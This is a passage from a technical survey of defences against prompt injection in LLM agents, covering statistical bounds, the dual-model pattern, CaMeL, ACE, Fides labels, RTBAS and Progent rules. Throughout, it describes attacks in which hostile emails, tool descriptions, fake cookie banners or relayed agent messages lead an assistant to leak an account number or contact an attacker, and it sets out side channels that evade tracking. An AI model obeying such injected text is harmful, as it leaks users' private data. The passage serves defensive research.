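Without a certificate, a developer can still test a defence and count the failures. If the defence stops the attack in all 629 of AgentDojo's security cases, the 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/629), or about 0.48%, compared with the bound of about 1.5% calculated earlier for 200 failed attempts. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter two-sided version, which would give 0.58% for the 629 cases.

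The 629 cases aren't independent, though, because they reuse the same 27 injection tasks. If all cases with the same injection task succeeded or failed together, there would be 27 independent trials, and the bound would be 10.5%. The right bound is probably between that and the one for 629 independent cases.

Repeated runs of the same cases provide less evidence than the same number of runs on different cases. *SecureGARD* (2026), which describes a system for governing agents' tool calls, reports no successful attacks in 1,908 runs on AgentDojo, made up of 477 cases run four times each. Treating all the runs as independent gives an upper bound of 0.16% on the attack success rate, while counting each case once gives 0.63%. The paper warns that zero observed successes are not an absolute guarantee.

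A statistical bound on leaks depends on where the attacks come from, however large the sample. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) states its bound for prompts drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and an adaptive attacker doesn't draw prompts that way. Nasr and colleagues' search, for example, usually beat defences that had stopped every stock attack. Even with a fixed, finite set of prompts, a test that finds no leaks can miss some, and an attacker who can search needs only one. In the paper's hypothetical example, the bound after an audit with no leaks still allows for 46 leaking records, or 1.12% of the set.

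*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) deals with this by tying each bound to a named distribution of misleading tools, so readers at least know which attacks it covers. A bound can also inherit errors from the scoring. In that paper, a language model helped decide whether each trial had succeeded, and it agreed with people on 93% of 200 audited outcomes. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports a similar problem with AgentDojo, where an audit found 11 attacks at the level of tool calls that the benchmark's official checks had missed.

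*The Same Zero* is mainly about defences that block every attack in a test, but for different reasons. One relied on the model's behaviour and another checked recipients against an approved list. Neither let any attack through in the first test. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time against the first defence and 0.5% against the list. All three attacks that got past the list changed a password, an action with no recipient to check. In a third test, with 16 attacks, the rates were 6.2% and zero. These counts are too small to rank the defences with much confidence, but the list failed for an identifiable reason that its designers could fix.

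Proving that a model has a weakness is easier than proving that it has none. Nazeri and colleagues fix one prompt and search the tree of possible responses for harmful ones. The model assigns each response an exact probability, so the sum over the harmful responses found so far is a proven lower bound on the chance of harm. For a given hostile email, the same method could establish a minimum probability that an agent obeys it, but failing to find a harmful response would not prove that the agent is safe.

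A developer can also keep counting failures after release. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when failures exceed a reference rate. The paper proves a limit on the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, without assuming that the failures are independent. But the monitor can react only after attacks have begun to succeed, and only if someone notices them. The mail assistant's user sees only a good summary, and so would have no failure to report.

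## Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Detectors and guard models still let most untrusted text reach the model that chooses the agent's tool calls. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes keeping all of it out. In this design, a language model called the planner reads the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, runs both models and keeps the untrusted text in variables.

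### Two models and a controller

With this design, the mail assistant would summarise the day's mail as follows:

1. The controller gives the planner the user's request.
2. The planner asks for the inbox. The controller fetches the emails, stores them as `$VAR1`, and tells the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the emails into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
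4. The planner asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user, and the controller fills in the text.

A hostile email that asks for the account number may still fool the quarantined model, but that model can only return text. The planner reads that text only if the controller can check it, as with a choice from a fixed list of categories.

The attacker can still make the summary false, or use it to persuade the user to paste private data into a website. The summary could also include an image whose web address contains text from other emails, which would leak that text as soon as the assistant displayed the image. Willison therefore wanted assistants to show links and images only from approved sites. He called his proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner would undo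 the protection.

Keeping untrusted text away from the planner still leaves a gap. In 2025 the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* described a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner correctly plans an email to whatever address the quarantined model finds in the notes. Anyone who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the document then goes there without any unplanned tool call.

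### How CaMeL runs a request

The same paper introduced CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", which keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes the main steps:

1. The planner reads the user's request and writes a program for it in a restricted version of Python.
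2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program one operation at a time and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which has to return a value of a stated type, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions.
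5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the arguments against a policy. If the policy forbids the call, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

Suppose the user tells the mail assistant, "Send my accountant my account number. Her address is in one of today's emails." The planner might write this program:

```python
emails = read_inbox(day="today")
address = query_quarantined_model(
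    "Find my accountant's email address",
    emails, output_type=EmailAddress)
number = look_up_account_number()
send_email(recipient=address, body=number)
```

As the program runs, the interpreter would attach tags like these:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `emails` | Inbox (untrusted) | The user |
| `address` | Inbox, through the quarantined model (untrusted) | The user |
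| `number` | Account lookup (trusted) | The user |

Suppose the policy for `send_email` requires that the recipient's address come from a trusted source, such as the user or an approved contact list, and that the recipient be permitted to read the body. This call fails both conditions, so the assistant has to ask the user before sending the email. If an impostor's email supplied the address, the user has a chance to notice. If the user had typed the address and listed the accountant as a permitted reader, the assistant would send the email without asking.

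The tags stop the call here. The required type gives little protection, because it keeps a paragraph of instructions out of the address field but accepts the attacker's address, which is a valid email address.

### What the design guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee as control-flow integrity. An agent has control-flow integrity if it always stays within a control-flow plan based on the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. A control-flow plan is a program that determines which tools run, and in what order, from the values that earlier steps return. CaMeL has control-flow integrity, so untrusted text can affect which planned branch runs but can't add a branch or a tool call.

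For example, the user might say, "If my accountant has asked for my account number, send it to the address in my contacts." The program would then look up the address and email the number only if the quarantined model answered that she had asked. A forged email could make the model answer this wrongly, and the accountant would receive a number she didn't need. But no email could add a second recipient.

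Control-flow integrity alone doesn't protect the values passed to each call. The policies protect those values, but only in the cases their writers anticipated. The guarantee also depends on the user's request containing no pasted-in attack, on trustworthy tool descriptions, and on an interpreter that works correctly and handles every call.

Willison points out that the design can also improve privacy. The company that runs the planner receives the user's request but none of the emails, and a smaller quarantined model might run on the user's own computer.

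### What it costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

The loss was much larger with an older model. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, measured a benign utility of 83.0% for an undefended GPT-4o agent and quote CaMeL's published figure of 53.6% for the same model. Under attack, CaMeL completed slightly more of the user's tasks than the undefended agent (54.5% against 50.0%). Writing a complete program in advance is harder than choosing one tool call at a time, so a better planner probably loses less.

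The policies can also make an agent less useful. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its utility in AgentDojo's banking environment. Paying a bill often means taking the payee's details from a document that someone else wrote, and the policies are designed to check that kind of flow. Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. If the policies block too many legitimate calls, users may get into the habit of approving every request without reading it.

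Bhagwatkar and colleagues reached the same 0% attack success rate with a much simpler defence, a language model that deletes suspicious instructions from each tool output. It kept benign utility at 74.1%. They concluded that the benchmark's attacks are too weak, and built a stronger, adaptive attack that exposes failures that the standard ones do not.

But their sanitiser, like a guard model, has to read the attacker's text. CaMeL's planner never reads that text, so an adaptive attacker can't manipulate the planner by refining the wording. The attacker can still look for wording that makes the quarantined model return a value that helps the attack. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's published results come from a fixed set of attacks.

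### Leaks that no argument carries

CaMeL's policies check the data in a tool call, but an observer can also learn something from whether the call happens at all. *PolicySniff* (2026) lists three such side channels that CaMeL's developers demonstrated in their own system:

- **Conditional requests:** a program contacts a website only if some private fact is true. The request reveals the fact even if it contains no private data.
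- **Errors:** a private value causes an error that changes the program's next visible action.
- **Timing:** a program with access to a clock can learn about private data from how long an operation takes.

CaMeL's interpreter doesn't give programs access to a clock. It also has a strict mode, which treats anything a program does under a condition as derived from the data in that condition. Strict mode handles the request and error examples that the developers tested.

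Garby and colleagues describe two further gaps. In one, a program sets a marker to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if the bank balance is low. If the balance is high, that branch doesn't run, so the interpreter never tags the marker as private. A later email that depends on the marker then passes the check, and its arrival reveals that the balance is high.

The other gap is in the ordinary code outside the interpreter that retries failed runs. Nothing tracks the information this code receives. Whether a policy blocked a run can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit. One bit is usually tolerable, but repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret.

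An outside attacker has limited ability to exploit these gaps. The attacker can't write the program, so a leak requires either a planner that happens to write a vulnerable one or a user who pastes hostile text into the request. Still, the gaps show that CaMeL's tracking is not a proof of confidentiality, and its developers called formal verification a "crucial direction" for further work.

### Checking the whole plan before it runs

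CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so an assistant may work for several minutes before a policy blocks the last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the first tool call. It converts the program into a finite set of states and transitions, and a standard verification tool searches every path for a violation.

In one example, a program reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address and sends him a message. A rule forbids messages to untrusted recipients, so the check rejects the program before it reads anything. The tool returns the path through the program that would break the rule, and the planner can use it to repair the program. Rules can also require something to happen eventually, such as closing an incident ticket, which CaMeL's call-by-call policies can't naturally express. The check treats a loop as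 if it could run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe program. Conditions that depend on actual values still have to be checked when the program runs.

Li, Mallick and colleagues, in *ACE*, a paper for a 2026 security conference, drop the assumption that tool descriptions are honest. They showed why with IsolateGPT, an earlier system that runs apps in isolation from one another. A malicious taxi app's description told the planner to leave out a competitor, and the user received only the malicious app's fare. ACE prevents this by planning before it looks at any installed app:

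1. The planner reads only the user's request. It invents the apps it would need, such as a file reader and an email sender, and writes a program that uses them.
2. Another model matches the invented apps to installed ones. It judges each pair separately, so one app's description can't affect the decision about another.
3. Ordinary code checks the matched program against the user's rules on where information may flow, and rejects it if any step breaks them.
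4. Each app runs in its own container, with only the permissions and data it needs.

In the paper's example of a rejected program, bank details are labelled "financial" and the email app has clearance only for "personal" data. The same rule would stop the mail assistant from emailing the account number, and would do so before the assistant had looked the number up. It would also stop a legitimate email to the accountant, because the clearance belongs to the app, not the recipient. CaMeL's reader tags can distinguish the two recipients, but only once the program is running.

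ACE never ran the attacker's app in 1,054 test cases from InjecAgent. In 2,000 trials on another benchmark, it ran the attacker's app three times, each time because the app suited the user's task. Depending on the model, ACE called the expected app in 60% to 85% of the InjecAgent cases, but InjecAgent doesn't measure whether the final answer is right. In three more demanding tests of tool use, ACE with GPT-4.1 got 80% to 95% of the final results right and averaged 12 to 21 seconds per request.

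### Simpler designs for narrower agents

Many agents don't need a general planner. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that follow it to different degrees:

| Design | How it works | What hostile content can still change |
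|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing the model does |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before reading any results | The arguments, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer for that document |
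| Dual model | The planner handles untrusted content only as variables | The contents of the variables |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Values, and the choice between planned branches |
| Context minimisation | The program removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The action chosen from the prompt |

Context minimisation is meant to guard against hostile text in the user's own prompt, so it does little for the mail assistant. Map-reduce would suit the assistant well. If a separate quarantined model summarised each email and ordinary code joined the results, a hostile email could distort only its own entry.

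An attacker can still do a lot of harm when an agent is limited to a fixed list of tools. One of the paper's case studies is an assistant that organises files. Even if its plan allows only finding and moving files, an injection might make it find sensitive ones and move them to a public network drive. In another case, an assistant emails today's schedule to the user's boss. Injected text in the calendar can't change the recipient, but it can rewrite the entire message.

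### Screens, code and teams of agents

A computer-use agent looks at the screen after every click, which a planner that never reads untrusted content can't do. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches for everything it expected might appear. A quarantined model looks at the screen and answers questions such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the interpreter picks the matching branch. The average program contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

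They tested this on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. On the 109 automatically scored tasks in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 set, the protected agent solved 31 on the first attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts. The paper's headline claim that the design retains up to 57% of performance is based on the 62, so it holds only if someone can tell which of the five attempts worked.

Attackers also have more ways to mislead an agent that works from a screen. In an attack the researchers call branch steering, they placed fake cookie banners inside advertisements. Nearly every program included a branch for closing such banners, so the agent clicked and landed on the attacker's site while still following its plan. A policy can check who will receive an email, but it can't tell from a click's coordinates what the click will do. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code, or using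 a second model to check, stopped only some of these attacks.

Coding agents also have to react as they work, because they must read an error before deciding how to fix it. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, set the agent's permissions in advance and leave the order of its actions open. Before the agent opens any file, a model reads the developer's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code turns the prediction into a limit on permissions that nothing in the files can expand. Each sub-agent then gets only the permissions it needs, so one that runs the tests can't edit the source code.

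In 75 attacked runs, the injected action happened three times, compared with 33 to 47 times under three less restrictive systems. The agent completed 68 of 75 repairs, about as many as with the other systems. The protection is looser than that of a fixed plan, because a hijacked agent can still do anything within its permissions, and an allowed test command may run hostile code from the project itself.

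Connecting several protected agents can create a new vulnerability. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. One agent read a database that contained an injection, and the coordinating agent safely stored the result in a variable. The coordinating agent then pasted the variable's contents into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the request as the user's own words, so its planner read the injection and added an email to the attacker.

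Their fix is to send instructions and untrusted values between agents separately, with the tags attached. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the fix. The fix reduced utility, but only modestly for the strongest models.

Google has adopted part of the idea in Chrome. It describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, as "inspired partially" by the dual-model pattern and CaMeL. The critic receives only metadata about a proposed action, and Google says it can veto actions that don't fit the user's goal. But Chrome's main planner still reads web pages, so an injection can reach it, and the protection depends on the critic's judgement.

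### Tasks that don't fit a plan

A fixed plan works when the planner can predict the kinds of steps a task will need, even without the details. For example, the planner doesn't need any names to handle the request "Tell my regular collaborators that I'm on holiday next week". The program can have a quarantined model identify the collaborators and then send one email to each.

Keeping untrusted text away from the planner works less well for open-ended investigation. A database agent normally runs a query, checks whether the result answers the question and tries another query if it doesn't. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the results from the planner removes this ability. The planner can write some fallbacks in advance, as in the computer-use experiments, but only for problems it has anticipated.

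Planning one step at a time is more flexible. Microsoft's Fides system calls its planner again after each action but hides the untrusted output from it. In the computer-use tests, this approach used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, compared with 1.88 times for a single complete plan, and solved a similar share of tasks. It also doesn't help when the next step depends on the hidden output.

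The request to answer the accountant's email and do what she asks is such a case. The planner has to write its program before anyone has read the email. It could include branches for sending the account number, moving a meeting or paying an invoice, but not for every request she might make. If the planner could read the email first, the assistant could carry out any request in it, including one from an impostor.

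## Labelling data and checking labels before each action

Information-flow control lets a planner read untrusted text but restricts what the agent may do afterwards. Ordinary code attaches trust and secrecy labels to data, carries them over when the agent combines data, and checks them before each tool call. CaMeL does this with tags on the variables of a program written in advance. Labels can also track data in an agent that chooses one step at a time.

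### How labels combine

Dorothy Denning worked out the theory in 1976, using labels that form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a least upper bound, called their join and written ⊔. Data may move only to a label that is at least as restrictive. In the simplest lattices, "secret" is more restrictive than "public", and "untrusted" is more restrictive than "trusted". If a program computes *z* from *x* and *y*, *z* gets the label ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*), so combined data take the highest secrecy and the lowest trust of their parts.

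A secrecy label can also be a list of permitted readers, and joining two labels then means taking the intersection of their lists. Microsoft applies this to Alex's unanswered mail. Alex and Priya may read Priya's email with the sales figures, and Alex and Marco may read Marco's email. A reply written after reading both has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the reply's label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send it to him.

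Kenneth Biba wrote matching rules for trust in the 1970s. Under his strict rule, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy. A mail assistant that obeyed this rule could never open the inbox. Biba also described a "low-water-mark" rule, under which a program may read anything, but its trust level drops to that of the least trustworthy data it has read. After reading a stranger's email, the assistant could keep working but no longer take actions that require trust.

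When the assistant copies the account number into an email, the data flows explicitly. CaMeL's leaks through conditional requests are implicit flows, because the secret determines whether a call happens rather than what the call contains.

### Fides, one step at a time

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe Microsoft's Fides system, starting with an ordinary agent to which they add labels. Suppose that the user asks this agent to summarise the day's mail, and one email tells it to send the account number to an outside address:

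1. The user's request is trusted and public, so the planner's context, meaning everything it has read so far, starts with that label.
2. The inbox tool returns emails labelled "untrusted, user only". The context takes the same label.
3. The hostile email persuades the model to look up the account number. The policy allows this, because the lookup changes nothing and sends nothing out.
4. The model tries to email the number to the attacker. The program blocks the call, because the decision to send came from an untrusted context and the attacker is not a permitted reader.

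The attack fails however it is worded, but the context stays untrusted, so if the user next asks the assistant to email a friend, the same check will block that email too.

Fides avoids this by hiding data in variables, as in the dual-model design. It hides only the parts of a tool result whose labels are more restrictive than the context's, so the planner can still read trusted fields. The same request now runs like this:

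| Step | What the planner reads | Label on the hidden data | Context label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a summary | The request | None | Trusted, public |
| The inbox tool returns the emails | The name of a variable | Untrusted, user only | Trusted, public |
| The quarantined model summarises them | The name of a second variable | Untrusted, user only | Trusted, public |
| The planner replies with the second variable | Nothing new | Untrusted, user only | Trusted, public |

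The planner can still email the friend afterwards, because its context is still trusted.

The planner can also read a variable's contents, but its context then takes on the variable's label. To limit what an injection can do, the planner can have the quarantined model return only a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. Fides includes this output type in the label. A yes-or-no answer drawn from an email is still untrusted, but a policy can allow it because it carries only one bit of information.

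One bit may be enough if the question is whether to send the account number. The bits can also add up, since ten yes-or-no answers have 1,024 possible combinations. But the join of two yes-or-no labels is another yes-or-no label, so the label doesn't show how many answers the planner has read.

Fides relies on two main policies. The first allows a consequential call only if the decision to make it came from a trusted context. A developer can apply this policy to only some arguments, for example by requiring an email's recipient to be trusted but allowing an untrusted summary in its body. The second policy allows data to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it. On its own, this doesn't stop an injection from controlling the agent's actions, but it limits what the injection can leak.

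### What the tracking can enforce

Costa and colleagues model the planner as a function that receives the latest message and returns one of three actions: query the model, call a tool, or finish. Tools read and write a shared store of data, *d*. For a given run, let *g* be the combined effect of its tool calls on the store. Write *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂ if two stores contain the same public data, though their secrets may differ. The run satisfies a property called explicit secrecy if, whenever *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂,

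*g*(*d*₁) =ₗ *g*(*d*₂)

The property guarantees that changing the secrets can't change any public data as long as the series of tool calls stays fixed. It doesn't cover what an observer could learn from the choice of calls, so it permits implicit flows. Noninterference would rule those out too, but the agent could then make almost no publicly visible calls after reading a secret. Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive, and point out that web browsers and the phone-monitoring system TaintDroid make the same compromise.

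The formal definition seems weaker than the label check because it fixes the arguments of each call. If the model reads an account number and types it into an email, the number is treated as a constant, so the email doesn't count as a leak under the definition. The label check would still block it.

This kind of tracking can also enforce safety properties, which are rules that some finite series of actions would break. An example is a rule against sending email after opening an outside file. The program can keep a history of the calls and stop the agent just before it breaks the rule. All of these guarantees depend on correct labels and on the same trusted request and tool descriptions that CaMeL needs.

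### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested Fides with GPT-4o against one of AgentDojo's strongest built-in attacks. The attack succeeded 152 times against a basic agent with no label checks, 21 times against Fides with its checks turned off, and never when the checks were on.

That zero leaves out three attacks that AgentDojo's own scoring counted as successes against the full system, which the researchers excluded after inspecting them. Across all the agents, they excluded cases in which the benchmark had counted a blocked call as a success, the policy had allowed the action, or the attack had only altered some text. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy. The researchers had also labelled a data field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. This tests the enforcement cleanly, but a real developer doesn't know in advance which fields attackers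 will use.

The checks are expensive for an agent that doesn't hide anything. These are the shares of user tasks completed without an attack:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Variables that stay hidden, with checks | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% |
| Fides, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

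Fides scored on average about eight percentage points higher than the basic agent with checks, and the gap grew to 16 points with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. GPT-4o often confused variable names or opened variables unnecessarily. In the travel tasks, where the policies rarely blocked anything, the variables mostly hindered it. The tests didn't use the restricted output types, so they didn't measure how well those work.

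A trusted label implies little about the quality of an agent's judgement. In one completed banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. The planner read the trusted amounts and dates, decided that a large payment looked suspicious, and changed the password without opening the hidden description. The policy allowed the change because no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

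### One email can taint everything after it

The basic agent fails so many tasks because any token in a language model's input may influence any later token. The safe rule is to give each output the join of all the labels in the context, so one untrusted email lowers the trust level of everything the model writes afterwards. Researchers call this label creep or taint explosion.

Hiding data in variables preserves the guarantee. Opening a variable does too, because the context then takes on the variable's label. But Costa and colleagues classify 20 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks as ones where the next step depends on the hidden text, including more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks.

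#### Estimating what mattered, then removing the rest

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, use a learned model to estimate which parts of the context the agent needs:

1. A screener marks the passages that seem relevant to the agent's next step. It is either a language model or a small neural network that uses attention scores, which measure how strongly each input token affects the output.
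2. The program computes the join of those passages' labels.
3. The program removes every passage whose label doesn't fit within that join, including any that the screener overlooked.
4. The agent's model chooses its next step from what remains. If the label breaks the policy for that tool call, the program asks the user.

If the screener wrongly classifies a hostile email as irrelevant, the program removes the email, so the agent can't obey it. If the screener wrongly classifies the email as relevant, the context becomes untrusted and the user may get an unnecessary approval request. Zhong and colleagues therefore argue that the screener's mistakes can reduce usefulness but not security.

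This holds for explicit flows, but the screener still reads the attacker's text, which can influence its choice of label and therefore what the program removes. With two levels of trust and two of secrecy, there are four possible labels, so the text can pass on at most two bits per step this way. This implicit flow is much safer than letting the screener approve the tool call itself.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. In one workspace case, the injection was in text labelled as the user's own, so the system didn't track it. Without attacks, utility fell by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention screener. Those tests counted every request for approval as a refusal, so a user who approved legitimate calls would lose less utility. The attention screener's result may also be partly due to its training data, which came from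 40 AgentDojo cases. In the banking tasks, the average running time rose from 4.4 seconds to 8.7 with the attention screener and 9.7 with the language-model screener.

#### Measuring influence inside the model

In *GIF* (2026), Štorek, Holzer and colleagues at Columbia University try to measure how much each passage influences the agent's output. Let *U* be a small random change, with variance τ, to the model's internal vectors for one passage, and let *Y* be the model's next token. They want to measure the mutual information *I*(*U*;*Y*), which is how much *Y* reveals about *U*. It is zero if the change has no effect on the token.

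Calculating this exactly is impractical for a large model, so they approximate the model near the given prompt. *J* measures how the model's final internal state responds to small changes in the passage, *W* turns that state into a score for each possible token, and *F* measures how sensitive the token probabilities are to those scores. With *M* = *J*ᵀ*W*ᵀ*FWJ*, the measure of influence is

*C* = ½ log det(1 + τ*M*)

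where 1 is the identity matrix. They prove, with a proof checked in Lean, that *I*(*U*;*Y*) ≤ *C* + *o*(τ) as τ approaches zero. The term *o*(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ.

The bound covers only very small changes around one prompt, while an attacker can replace the whole email. A low score also doesn't prove that an email was harmless. If the model is almost certain of its next token, *F* is close to zero, and every passage can get a score near zero, including the email that made the model certain. Ranking the passages may still identify the email, and Štorek and colleagues use rankings rather than raw scores.

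On AgentDojo, they measured how well the highest-ranked tokens distinguished successful attacks from other runs. The AUC, averaged over six models, was between 0.75 and 0.91, depending on how many tokens they counted. Their reimplementation of RTBAS's attention method scored between 0.56 and 0.84. This scoring used the benchmark's record of which tokens were injected, which a deployed system wouldn't have.

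In practice, a language model allowed or denied the action based on the top-ranked passages. This worked about as well as giving the same model the full transcript, or somewhat better. With one passage highlighted, it used 63% to 73% fewer tokens on two injection benchmarks. A small model could also rank the passages for a model 200 times larger with almost no loss of accuracy, although the theorem then applies to the small model and not to the agent's model.

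This final judge is a guard model that reads the attacker's text, so the proof doesn't cover its decisions. RTBAS's attention scores are less accurate, but its guarantee is stronger because it removes the text it ignores. A developer could probably combine the two by using the Columbia measure to choose which passages to keep and removing the rest before the agent acts. Errors in the measure would then mostly make the agent less useful.

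### Counting the approvals that labels save

Many commercial agents ask a person to approve every consequential action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should compare agents that use label checks with these commercial agents, not with agents that act freely. It defines autonomy as the share of consequential actions that an agent can take securely without human approval.

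Their experiments use two measures based on *v*, the number of calls in a run that need approval. The approval load is the sum of *v* over all successfully completed tasks. TCR@*k* is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with *v* ≤ *k*, so TCR@0 counts only tasks completed without any approvals.

They also built Prudentia, a version of Fides whose planner knows the labels and policies. The planner is designed to explain why it needs to open a variable before doing so. It can also ask the user to endorse the contents, which means declaring untrusted data trusted. If an email contains ten tasks for the agent, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. But if the user overlooks a hostile instruction in an endorsed email, the planner can act on it as though the user had written it.

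These are the AgentDojo results with GPT-5, averaged over repeated runs:

| Agent | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approval load | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, approval for every consequential call | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Basic, with label checks | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| Fides | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

Labels alone eliminate about a fifth of the approvals here, and better planning eliminates most of the rest. But the planning needs a capable model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks without approval than Fides (42.5% against 50.3%) and had a higher approval load (23.8 against 7.8), partly because Fides completed fewer tasks overall and failed tasks don't count towards the load. Prudentia also costs more to run, averaging 3.9 cents per banking task with GPT-4o, compared with 1.5 for Fides and 0.4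 for the basic agent with labels.

For AgentDojo, Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would approve legitimate calls and stop malicious ones, and they didn't measure attacks. They measured attacks on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent in every setting.

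WASP is close to an ideal case for hiding data, because its users ask the agent only to comment or upvote, and it can do either without reading what strangers have written. On AgentDojo, where some tasks depend on untrusted content, even Prudentia with GPT-5 needed some approvals.

### What Microsoft has released

Microsoft has added labels to several products for developers, mostly as options or experiments. GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, can attach labels to its results if a developer turns the feature on. It labels files and issues from public repositories "public" and "untrusted", and those from private repositories "private" and "trusted". These labels are coarse, since a private repository may contain text that someone copied from outside.

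These labels are enough to stop one known attack, in which a stranger opens an issue in a public repository and asks the agent to post material from a private one. Once the agent has read both the issue and the private material, its context is labelled untrusted and private, and the policy stops it from posting publicly. The policy does not interrupt an agent that works only in public repositories or only in private ones.

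GitHub's command-line assistant, Copilot CLI, has an experimental setting that keeps a context label and checks it before certain calls. It covers only some of the GitHub server's tools and no other servers. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, can also hide untrusted results in variables, provide a quarantined model, and either block a call that breaks a policy or ask the user about it.

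For tools without labels, Microsoft suggests using the descriptions that some servers already provide. A tool that only reads data from a closed system could always run, while one that reads from the open web could run only if its arguments are public. The second rule would stop the mail assistant from putting the account number in a web address. Microsoft has also released a gateway that adds finer labels to existing servers, but a developer has to describe each tool's output, write code that carries labels through the tool, and write or choose a policy for it.

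## Fixed rules on tool calls, and who writes them

A label has no effect until a policy states what it permits. Many developers skip the labels and write rules about the tool calls themselves, such as which addresses the mail assistant may write to. A reference monitor then checks each call against the rules.

The idea comes from a 1972 study for the US Air Force by James Anderson, who set three requirements for such a monitor. Narisetty and colleagues use them as a checklist for agents:

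- **Always invoked:** the monitor has to check every call, including web fetches as well as outgoing email.
- **Tamperproof:** the agent must have no way to change the monitor or its rules. This is harder to ensure for a coding agent that can run commands on the same computer.
- **Small enough to verify:** people must be able to establish that the monitor works correctly. They can do this for a short program that compares an address with a list, but not for a language model.

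### Rules for the mail assistant

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a monitor whose rules each name a tool, allow or forbid it, and can set conditions on its arguments. A rule can also include a fallback for blocked calls, which stops the agent, asks the user or returns an error message. Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to send a summary of the day's mail to a colleague, Dana. In simplified notation, the policy might be:

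```
allow   read_inbox              when day == "today"
allow   send_email              when recipient == "dana@example.com"
forbid  look_up_account_number  fallback: ask the user
```

Progent checks the "forbid" rules first and then the "allow" rules, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. If the inbox contains a hostile email, the task might run like this:

1. The assistant asks for today's inbox. The first rule allows the call.
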